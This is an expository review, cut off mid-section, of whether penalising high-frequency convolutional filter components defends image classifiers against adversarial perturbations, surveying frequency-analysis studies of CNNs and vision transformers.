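# Penalising high frequencies in convolutional filters as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and its limits for vision transformers

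## Background: frequencies, filters and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, are known to be vulnerable, and the perturbations that fool them often carry much of their energy in high spatial frequencies, meaning fine, rapidly varying detail. This suggested a defence that penalises, during training, the high-frequency part of the small learned filters the network uses to process an image, pushing the network towards broader shapes. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) proposed such a penalty on the filters' cosine coefficients in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, and reported better robustness with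 no attacked images in the training data.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools another with different layers or different training images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers can also be fooled by such images.

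Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial perturbations in a way that most of the field would accept. Let $x$ be an image that a classifier assigns to its correct class $c$. The attacker may replace $x$ with any valid image $z$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives $z$ a class other than $c$, and the adversarial perturbation is then $\delta = z - x$.

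The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget. It usually limits the change to each pixel value separately (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), but sometimes limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the $\ell_2$ distance). Per-pixel budgets are given on a scale where 1/255 is one brightness step. The usual ones are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses both. The usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is much tighter, since a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. Lukasik and colleagues mention the complaint that perturbations as large as the standard per-pixel budgets allow are easy to detect.

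To find a perturbation, an attacker needs a search method. The common one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $y$ is the true label. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to within it.

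Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD had a robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. The choice of attack matters as much as the budget, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. PGD itself can be weak. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD failed because the gradients were zero at almost every pixel. The attack began to work when they divided the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions.

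Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose: two improved versions of PGD with different loss functions; FAB, which also uses gradients; and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They intended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it is still used that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chose it for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks.

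The most successful defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the procedure perturbs the current batch of images against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

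and in 2017 their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The inner maximum is expensive, since every training step contains a full PGD attack. Hence the appeal of native robustness, the name that Lukasik and colleagues give to robustness obtained from ordinary training data alone. They expect less of it. A natively robust model should resist attacks with very small budgets, and they say plainly that its robustness will not match what adversarial training gives.

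### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. The Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, one for each spacing and orientation that fits in the image. For an image $I$ that is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the coefficient of the wave with $u$ cycles across and $v$ cycles down is

$$\hat I(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\sum_{y=0}^{H-1} I(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W + vy/H)}.$$

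The Fourier transform computes each coefficient by multiplying the image by a wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. A large coefficient means that the image contains much of that wave. The wave is a complex exponential, which combines a cosine and a sine, so the coefficient records both the wave's strength and its position. The inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly. Some texts, including MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025), divide the sum by the number of pixels, which is only a difference in convention.

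The wave with $u = v = 0$ is flat, and its coefficient measures overall brightness. The highest-frequency wave that a row of pixels can represent alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, because most of the visible world is smooth, with detail concentrated at edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, therefore use "high" and "low" relative to natural images. By that standard, even random noise with equal energy at every frequency counts as high-frequency, so the term is ambiguous when a paper applies it to a perturbation without giving a cutoff.

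The cosine transform is a close relative that uses real numbers only, and it suits small grids such as filters. For a filter of $k \times k$ weights, its building blocks are the patterns

$$V_{i,j}(m,n) = \cos\left[\frac{\pi i}{k}\left(m+\tfrac12\right)\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi j}{k}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

with $i$ and $j$ running from 0 to $k-1$. A 3×3 filter is thus a weighted sum of nine patterns, from a flat one at $(0,0)$ to a chequered one at $(2,2)$.

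Waves matter here because of what convolution does to them. To convolve an image with a filter is to slide a small grid of weights across it and replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. If the input is a pure wave, the output is the same wave at the same frequency, only stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted. MIT CSAIL's *Linearity, Fourier, Aliasing and deblurring*, a draft textbook chapter, builds its whole treatment on this fact, the convolution theorem:

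$$\widehat{I * g} = \hat I \cdot \hat g.$$

Filtering an image multiplies each of its frequency components by the filter's frequency response, $\hat g$, at that frequency. This result, the convolution theorem, is exact only if the image wraps around at its edges. Photographs do not, so in a real network the theorem describes the interior of the image better than the border.

### Two filters and one perturbation

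A single row of pixels is enough to show the theorem at work. Take the averaging filter $[1,1,1]/3$ and the filter $[-1,2,-1]/4$, which compares a pixel with its two neighbours. For a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel, their responses are

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\omega}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-\cos\omega}{2}.$$

At frequency zero ($\omega = 0$), the averaging filter has response 1 and the comparing filter has response 0. At the highest frequency ($\omega = \pi$), the comparing filter has response 1 and the averaging filter has response $-1/3$, so it reduces the signal to a third of its amplitude and flips its sign.

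If an attacker adds the alternating pattern $+\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, \dots$ to a flat grey patch of brightness $c$, each pixel that receives $+\varepsilon$ has two neighbours that receive $-\varepsilon$. At such a pixel, the averaging filter outputs $c + (-\varepsilon + \varepsilon - \varepsilon)/3 = c - \varepsilon/3$, which keeps the grey and reduces the perturbation to a third of its size. The comparing filter outputs $(\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon)/4 = \varepsilon$, which removes the grey and keeps the perturbation at full size. A network built from comparing filters would therefore pass on only the perturbation from this patch.

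Suppose instead that the attacker adds $+\varepsilon$ to every pixel. This shift uses exactly as much of the per-pixel budget as the alternating pattern, but now the averaging filter passes the perturbation in full and the comparing filter removes it. Smoothing therefore protects against the alternating pattern but not the uniform shift.

The averaging filter is also a multiple of the flat cosine pattern of length three, and the other filter is a multiple of the fastest. The averaging filter therefore has no high-frequency cosine coefficient, but it still lets a third of the fastest wave through. Although a filter's cosine coefficients and frequency response are related, a penalty that sets the high-frequency coefficients to zero does not eliminate the filter's response to high frequencies.

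### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network (CNN) is a stack of layers, each with many small filters, commonly 3×3 to 7×7 weights. The first layer's input is the image's three colour channels. Each output channel of a layer is a sum of convolutions, one per input channel, followed by a simple nonlinear function applied to each value. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, and each output value depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer's input. At several points the network downsamples, such as by keeping every second value in each direction, so that later filters cover larger parts of the image. Careless downsampling turns high frequencies into false low ones, an effect called aliasing. A final layer converts the last set of channels into one score per class. The convolution theorem holds for each convolution but not for the whole network,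 because the nonlinear functions mix frequencies.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer (ViT) that cuts an image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and flattens each patch into a list of numbers. One learned matrix, the patch embedding, maps each list to a vector called a token. A 224×224 colour image gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each, and in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, the tokens also have 768 entries. The model adds a learned code for each patch's position, plus one extra token whose final state is used for classification. The tokens then pass through alternating layers of two kinds. A self-attention layer gives each token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their content, and a small network then processes each token separately. ViT-Base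 has 12 such pairs of layers and 86 million weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that little of this design is specific to images, since every layer of a CNN is local, whereas self-attention is global from the first layer. Each of the 768 outputs of the patch embedding is in effect a 16×16 filter applied once per patch, without overlap. These are the only spatial filters in the standard ViT that could be penalised.

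### Three meanings of "high-frequency"

Papers on this subject describe perturbations, models and filters as "high-frequency", often in the same paragraph, and this causes much of the confusion in the literature.

The frequency content of a perturbation is the Fourier transform of $\delta$. For image corruptions such as fog and noise, Yin and colleagues measure the fraction of the change's energy that remains after they remove its low frequencies. This calculation does not use the model, although an attacker who follows a model's gradients will produce perturbations that depend on that model.

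Frequency sensitivity is a property of a whole model and describes how strongly its output reacts to a change in the input at a given frequency. There are two common ways to measure it. Yin and colleagues add a single wave of fixed strength to the test images, record the error rate, and repeat this for every wave; they call the resulting chart a Fourier heat map. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They prove that its Fourier transform is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, and they report the share of the gradient's power in each frequency band, averaged over many images. These shares add up to one, so a model can look much improved on this measure by moving its sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones, even if its gradient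 is as large as before.

Frequency response, finally, belongs to a single filter, and anyone can compute it from the weights without an image or an attack.

The three can vary separately. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that later layers can in principle undo the smoothing, so smoother filters do not necessarily make a model less sensitive. In the example above, the averaging filter cuts the alternating pattern to a third, and a later layer with weights three times as large restores it. A model's sensitivity also does not determine the spectrum of a successful perturbation. Each PGD step under a per-pixel budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so pixels with tiny and huge gradients change by the same amount, and the resulting pattern has a different spectrum from the gradient's.

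Theory also suggests that high-frequency filters do not fully explain why CNNs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies CNNs with random, untrained weights. It proves that, for typical inputs, a single gradient step finds a perturbation that flips the network's decision. The perturbation's Euclidean length is about the input's length divided by the square root of its number of values, up to a constant factor. The proof treats each frequency separately and shows that, with high probability, a random convolutional layer scales any frequency by factors between two fixed constants. These networks are therefore fragile even though their layers have no strong preference for fine detail. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much and a smooth nonlinearity, which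 excludes the popular ReLU function, and trained networks may fail for additional reasons.

### The argument in five premises

The case for filter penalties as a defence, extended to transformers, needs all of the following to be true.

1. The weakness is high-frequency: the perturbations that defeat CNNs lie mainly in fine detail, and the models are most sensitive there.
2. The filters cause it, through their frequency responses.
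3. Penalising the filters' high frequencies removes the sensitivity from the whole model, and later layers do not restore it.
4. Removing that sensitivity gives robustness, which means higher accuracy under a strong attack at a stated budget, even when the attacker is free to use lower frequencies.
5. The method carries over to vision transformers, whose only spatial filters are in the patch embedding.

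## Are adversarial perturbations really high-frequency?

There is respectable evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, lists several supporting studies. Zhang and colleagues found that high frequencies dominated the successful universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different images. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation: people classify images mostly by their low frequencies, whereas a network can use the whole range, so an attacker can alter frequencies that people cannot see. However, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) object that most of the experiments behind this belief used only CIFAR-10, and their own results on larger photographs look quite different.

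### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measurement is to run an attack such as PGD on every test image and average the Fourier transforms of the perturbations that succeed. This average spectrum shows how the energy of one attack's perturbations was spread across frequencies against one model, but not that the attack needed those frequencies, because a perturbation built from others might have worked as well. Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics always depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and they blame this for many false claims about detecting attacks.

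The Fourier heat map, which charts the error rate for each added wave, measures the model's reaction instead. Each test image $X$ becomes

$$X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is the wave, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, $v$ is its strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Nobody fits the wave to the image or to the model. A high error rate is therefore strong evidence of weakness, since even a blind change does damage. A low error rate proves little, because a real attacker can combine many waves and choose them to suit the image. The waves are also large: Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$ on CIFAR-10, which is eight times the usual Euclidean budget.

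Band-limited attacks come closest to the question that matters for a defence. Here the attacker optimises as usual but may use only certain frequencies. Maiya and colleagues write one step of such an attack as

$$\delta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\left(M \odot D(\nabla_x L)\right)\right).$$

The attack computes the cosine transform $D$ of the loss gradient, multiplies it by a mask $M$ that is 1 for the allowed frequencies and 0 for the rest, applies the inverse transform, and takes the usual PGD sign step. If an attack limited to low frequencies succeeds, high frequencies are not necessary for an adversarial perturbation, whatever the average spectrum looks like.

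The sign step, however, turns a sine wave into a square wave, which has only about 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher multiples of it. A "low-frequency" attack under a per-pixel budget therefore contains some high-frequency energy, which could make low frequencies look more dangerous than they are. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the sign step so that their method is compatible with AutoAttack. Attacks with a Euclidean budget do not need the sign step and stay inside their frequency band.

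### The spectra that Yin and colleagues measured

Yin and colleagues measured the average spectra of PGD perturbations over the whole test set, for an ordinary CNN and an adversarially trained one. Against the ordinary network, the perturbations had roughly equal energy at every frequency. Yin and colleagues describe them in the text as more concentrated in high frequencies "relative to the statistics of natural images", and in the caption as uniformly distributed. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a mostly low-frequency spectrum, like that of natural images. The same attack can therefore produce quite different spectra on networks that do the same task.

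The heat maps for CIFAR-10 average the error over 1,000 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and adding Gaussian noise to the training images both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a 50-layer CNN) was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some single waves cut its accuracy to below 30%. But this chart covers only the central 63×63 waves, which go up to 31 cycles across the image, while an image 224 pixels wide can hold 112. The chart therefore leaves out the finest detail, and most of what looks like "high frequency" on it is in the lower third of the full range.

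Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon", and they apply this to JPEG compression. Several groups had proposed compressing images before classifying them, on the theory that this discards fine detail and the perturbation with it. Compression may well remove a perturbation if the attacker did not expect it. But the ordinary network is not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who expects compression should easily find errors using the frequencies that survive it. The same objection applies to any defence that works only by removing high frequencies. Yin and colleagues predicted this weakness from the heat maps, and testing the prediction required band-limited attacks.

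### "More than photographs" and "mostly"

The qualifier "relative to natural images" makes the claim much weaker than it sounds, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. Suppose a photograph has 99% of its energy in low frequencies and 1% in high ones, while a perturbation has 80% and 20%. The perturbation's share of high-frequency energy is twenty times the photograph's, yet the perturbation is still mostly low-frequency. Almost any pattern that doesn't resemble a photograph will be high-frequency relative to natural images.

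A perturbation can be "mostly high-frequency" without favouring high frequencies, because a two-dimensional grid has more high frequencies than low ones. A 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies. To compute the high-frequency share of an image corruption, Yin and colleagues keep a 27×27 square around the highest frequency, which contains 729 of the 1,024. A flat spectrum therefore scores 71% on their measure.

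The same counting problem may explain why two papers seem to disagree about CIFAR-10. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that models trained on it are most sensitive to high frequencies and that the spectra of attacks closely follow this sensitivity, whereas Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum. But Krishnamachari and colleagues add up the power in rings around frequency zero, and rings further out contain more waves until they reach the edge of the grid, so even a flat spectrum would give a rising curve on their chart.

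For a defender, in any case, the useful question is how much an attacker loses by giving up the high frequencies altogether.

### The answer depends on the dataset

Maiya and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, at each of 64 cosine frequencies, from lowest to highest. They used the standard per-pixel budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the ImageNet budget on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a normally trained network worked better at higher frequencies, and adversarial training reversed this pattern. There was no reversal on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, where low to middle frequencies already affected the network's output most before adversarial training, which then improved robustness across the whole spectrum.

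To test whether the small size of CIFAR-10 images explains this, Maiya and colleagues shrank the images in the two larger datasets and retrained. They saw similar behaviour. The frequency pattern of the gradients also held for VGG-16, an older CNN design, and for attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation, so the leak from the sign step probably does not explain it.

They also trained networks on images with part of the spectrum deleted. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting almost all of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network can evidently rely more on fine detail than an ImageNet network can.

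Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, asked how small a perturbation can be if it has to stay within a given band. For a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, they define the margin of an image $x$ as

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

where $F$ is the network's decision. A small margin means a weak band. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, in a series of equal-sized blocks running from the lowest to the highest cosine frequencies. All the distances are Euclidean, so nothing leaks between bands.

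On ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. An attacker confined to high frequencies therefore needed a much larger perturbation than one confined to low frequencies, the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across the spectrum.

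The best evidence that the data cause the pattern comes from the next experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. They took the cosine transform of every image, flipped it so that low and high frequencies changed places, and trained networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet the weak band moved with the data, although not as an exact mirror image. The kind of network and the training method had not changed, so neither can explain why one band is weaker than another. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these smoothed images was almost insensitive to high-frequency changes and lost only about 3% accuracy on the original test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only 27% accuracy on smoothed images, so it had come to depend on the missing detail.

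Studies do not quite agree about CIFAR-10. Models were most vulnerable to high frequencies in the single-frequency attacks of Maiya and colleagues, but high frequencies hardly stand out in the margins measured by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who used a different network and a different budget. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, and that TinyImageNet models are much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Results for ImageNet also differ. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet models are most sensitive to middle frequencies, and they cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which low-frequency attacks could not easily fool such models. Some of this disagreement probably comes from where each study draws the line between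 "low" and "middle". None of these results shows ImageNet models to be most vulnerable to the highest frequencies.

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) adds SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, but most of the information about the digit is in low frequencies. With the heat-map method, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while an SVHN network was sensitive only to low ones. The average spectrum of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network was again nearly uniform.

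They then trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its smoothed copy, using the loss

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives the class scores and $x^{\text{low}}$ is the image without its high frequencies. Under PGD at a budget just below 8/255, the best SVHN network had a robust accuracy of 41%. On CIFAR-10, and on a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs, robust accuracy was zero at every filter setting they tried.

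These results cast doubt on the premise that high-frequency sensitivity is the main weakness. If it were, the constraint should have helped most on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network had that sensitivity, but it helped only on SVHN, where the ordinary network did not. On the ImageNet selection, a loss that tied the outputs to both a smoothed copy and a copy with only fine detail did better, with up to 36% robust accuracy, and the same approach reached 12% on CIFAR-10. These figures may be too high because they come from PGD alone, but a stronger attack could not have lowered the accuracies that were already zero.

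In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) removed frequency bands from test images and measured the loss of accuracy, which shows what a network relies on without using adversarial attacks. To avoid an arbitrary cutoff, they gave each band an equal share of the dataset's average energy, using five bands for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ten for a set of animal photographs from ImageNet and a set of faces. Because photographs have little energy at high frequencies, the outermost band covers a large part of the spectrum.

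On CIFAR-10 the third and fourth of the five bands mattered most, and on SVHN the second and third. On the animals and faces, lower bands tended to matter more. The curves had much the same shape across three families of CNN but differed radically between datasets. Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the size of the change to the image, which is closer to an attacker's concern. By this measure, middle and higher bands mattered more on every dataset. They suggest "mid-frequency" as a better name for the bias and report no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency one. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, from 2022, goes further, finding that image classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

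### Measurements on current models

Most of the recent measurements concern models that combine images with text, and their results conflict. The best support for the premise that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency comes from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a study of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Attacks on CLIP drifted towards middle and high frequencies even when not restricted to them. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to move CLIP's internal representation of the image as far as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. This movement is not the same measure as the rate of wrong answers.

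*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, with band-limited PGD at 8/255 on 400 samples. The attack succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82% with high ones, although low-frequency attacks changed the model's answer slightly more often (95.5% against 94.75%). Budgets may explain much of the difference from the CLIP results, because low-frequency attacks on CLIP were especially weak below 4/255, whereas 8/255 may be enough for both low- and high-frequency attacks to succeed. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and measures of success, but it fits with how budgets behave elsewhere.

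Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, searched for harmful changes using only a model's outputs. On real photographs, changes in a narrow middle band altered the captions of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, more than changes in the highest band did. The average drift in meaning was 0.168 for the middle band and 0.133 for the highest, where 0 means no change. This is weak evidence for ranking the bands, because Vice and colleagues chose the mid-band changes for their effect on captions and the high-band ones for their effect on another task, judging whether a picture is real. They left out low frequencies because the changes were visible. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures imperceptible, so visibility does not rule out the low band in general.

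In *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, Liang and Pun (2026) still repeat the premise that perturbations are mainly in middle to high frequencies. Their defence sharpens images before the attack, which strengthens fine detail. In one test, they built attacks on a ResNet-50 at 10/255 and tried them on 17 other models. Mild sharpening raised average accuracy from 41.3% to 56.0%. This does not directly contradict the premise, because sharpening changes the image and not the perturbation. It does suggest that fine detail in an image can help as well as hurt, and that removing it could have drawbacks.

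### The version that survives

The premise holds only in part. Attacks on ordinarily trained networks produce perturbations with a far larger share of fine detail than photographs have, and on CIFAR-10, networks are at least as vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations as to low-frequency ones. At very small perturbation budgets, high frequencies may also be the easiest to exploit in some current models, as they are in CLIP. But at standard budgets an attacker can also succeed with lower frequencies, and on ImageNet, models are usually more vulnerable at low and middle frequencies than at high ones.

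A filter penalty that worked perfectly would therefore block only one of several attack routes on CIFAR-10, and probably not the main one on ImageNet. It is most likely to help at the very small perturbation budgets where Lukasik and colleagues expect native robustness to help, because being forced into a less efficient frequency band hinders an attacker most when the perturbation must be small.

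## Why convolutional networks become sensitive to high frequencies

A filter penalty makes sense only if the filters cause the sensitivity, which could also come from the training data or from downsampling. Fine detail in the training images may help to predict the labels, in which case any good classifier would learn to use it. Downsampling shrinks the network's feature maps by discarding pixels, which turns fine detail into false broad patterns (aliasing). All three causes have some experimental support, and they can occur in the same network.

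### Fine detail that predicts the label

The training loss rewards only correct labels, so if the texture of fur helps to separate cats from frogs, a network will use it, whether or not a person would notice it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* and tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They split the spectrum of each image at a radius $r$, putting frequencies within $r$ of zero into a low-frequency image and the rest into a high-frequency one.

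They show eight test images, split at $r = 12$, whose low-frequency versions look almost the same as the originals. The network misclassified the low-frequency versions but correctly classified the originals and the high-frequency versions, in which a person can barely see anything. Eight selected images prove that this can happen, but not that it is common.

For such an image, accuracy and robustness conflict if the attacker's budget covers the difference between the image and its smoothed copy. The smoothed copy looks unchanged to a person, but the network classifies it differently, so it is an adversarial example within that budget. Smoothing can change the pixels beside a sharp edge by much more than 8/255, so the conflict need not arise at standard budgets.

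Wang and colleagues then trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on unaltered images. Networks trained on only the low frequencies reached 62% accuracy at $r = 4$ and 77% at $r = 16$. Those trained on only the high frequencies fitted their training images almost perfectly (94% to 99%) but scored between 9% and 20% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. These low scores are weak evidence against the idea that fine detail predicts the label, because the networks had never seen broad shading and had to classify images dominated by it. Testing on the high-frequency part of new images would have been a better measure.

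The smoothing experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues is more informative, because it showed that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks depend heavily on fine detail that improves their accuracy only slightly. That small gain is apparently enough for them to learn it.

Networks also seem to learn the detail late. After one pass through the training data, the network of Wang and colleagues could classify about 40% of the training images from very blurred versions ($r = 4$). When they shuffled the labels, the network had to memorise each image. It needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that helped it classify the very blurred versions. The preference for broad shapes disappeared when they no longer predicted the label, which suggests that the preference comes from the data and not from the network.

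*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the frequency of an image from the frequency of the function a network computes, meaning how fast the output changes as the input changes. Studies report that networks learn low frequencies first in both senses, and the two results are easy to confuse. But a function can change quickly in response to a smooth pattern, so a network that has learned only broad shapes is not necessarily robust.

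The data cannot be the whole explanation, because networks of different designs react differently to the same frequencies after training on the same images.

### Why waves make good attacks on a convolution

The convolution theorem holds because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. Take a row of $N$ pixels that wraps around at the ends. Convolving it with a filter $g$ is the same as multiplying it by a matrix $C$ with entries $C_{m,n} = g(m-n)$, where the index wraps around too. For four pixels and the comparing filter $[-1,2,-1]/4$, the matrix is

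$$C = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $C$ is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying $C$ by the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ gives the same pattern, while the flat pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ gives zero.

Every other wave behaves in the same way. Let $v_k(n) = e^{2\pi i kn/N}$ be the wave with $k$ cycles along the row. Then, with $j = m-n$,

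$$(Cv_k)(m) = \sum_{n} g(m-n)\,e^{2\pi i kn/N} = e^{2\pi i km/N}\sum_{j} g(j)\,e^{-2\pi i kj/N} = \hat g(k)\,v_k(m).$$

The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor $\hat g(k)$, the filter's frequency response. Now write a perturbation as a sum of waves, $\delta = \sum_k a_k v_k$. The waves are at right angles to each other, so their energies add:

$$\|C\delta\|_2^2 = N\sum_k |\hat g(k)|^2\,|a_k|^2.$$

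An attacker who can only add a perturbation of limited Euclidean norm changes the output most by putting all of it into the wave with the largest response. The waves are the singular vectors of the convolution, and the sizes of the responses are its singular values.

Depth makes the differences larger, because the responses of successive convolutions multiply. If each of ten layers amplifies one wave by 1.2 and leaves another unchanged, the first comes out about six times stronger than the second.

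Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved that the worst perturbation for a convolutional layer with many channels is a single wave with a particular mix of colours. The proof covers skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. It does not cover the nonlinear functions between layers, so for real networks it only gives a reason to expect single waves to be damaging.

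Tsuzuku and Sato found that adding a single wave to images can change many of a convolutional network's predictions. Their attack adds the same wave to every image, whatever the image contains. To choose the wave, the attacker tries each frequency on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predictions, which requires only the model's predictions. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, the best wave changed between 51% and 82% of the predictions of four CNNs, while random noise within the same budget changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, a single frequency used against four networks changed 35% to 50% of predictions at 10/255, and 62% to 76% at 20/255. Changing one pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect.

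In the same test, a fully connected network had no especially sensitive frequencies on most datasets. Every unit in such a network has a separate weight for every input, and no weights are shared between positions. The result supports the idea that convolution is responsible, but fully connected networks are also much worse at classifying photographs, which may account for some of the difference.

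The derivation has a larger gap, however, because it shows that the worst perturbation of a linear CNN is a wave but not that the wave is high-frequency. The frequency depends on the learned weights. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found their networks sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones, and they call the idea that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency a "common myth".

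### What training does to a linear convolutional network

Explaining why convolutional networks become sensitive to high-frequency waves in particular, rather than to waves in general, requires knowing which weights training produces. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) partly answered this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. They studied networks that have no nonlinear functions and separate two classes with a single output. Such a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with one list of weights $\beta$, however many layers it has. A convolutional version and a fully connected version can compute the same functions, so any difference in what they learn must come from training.

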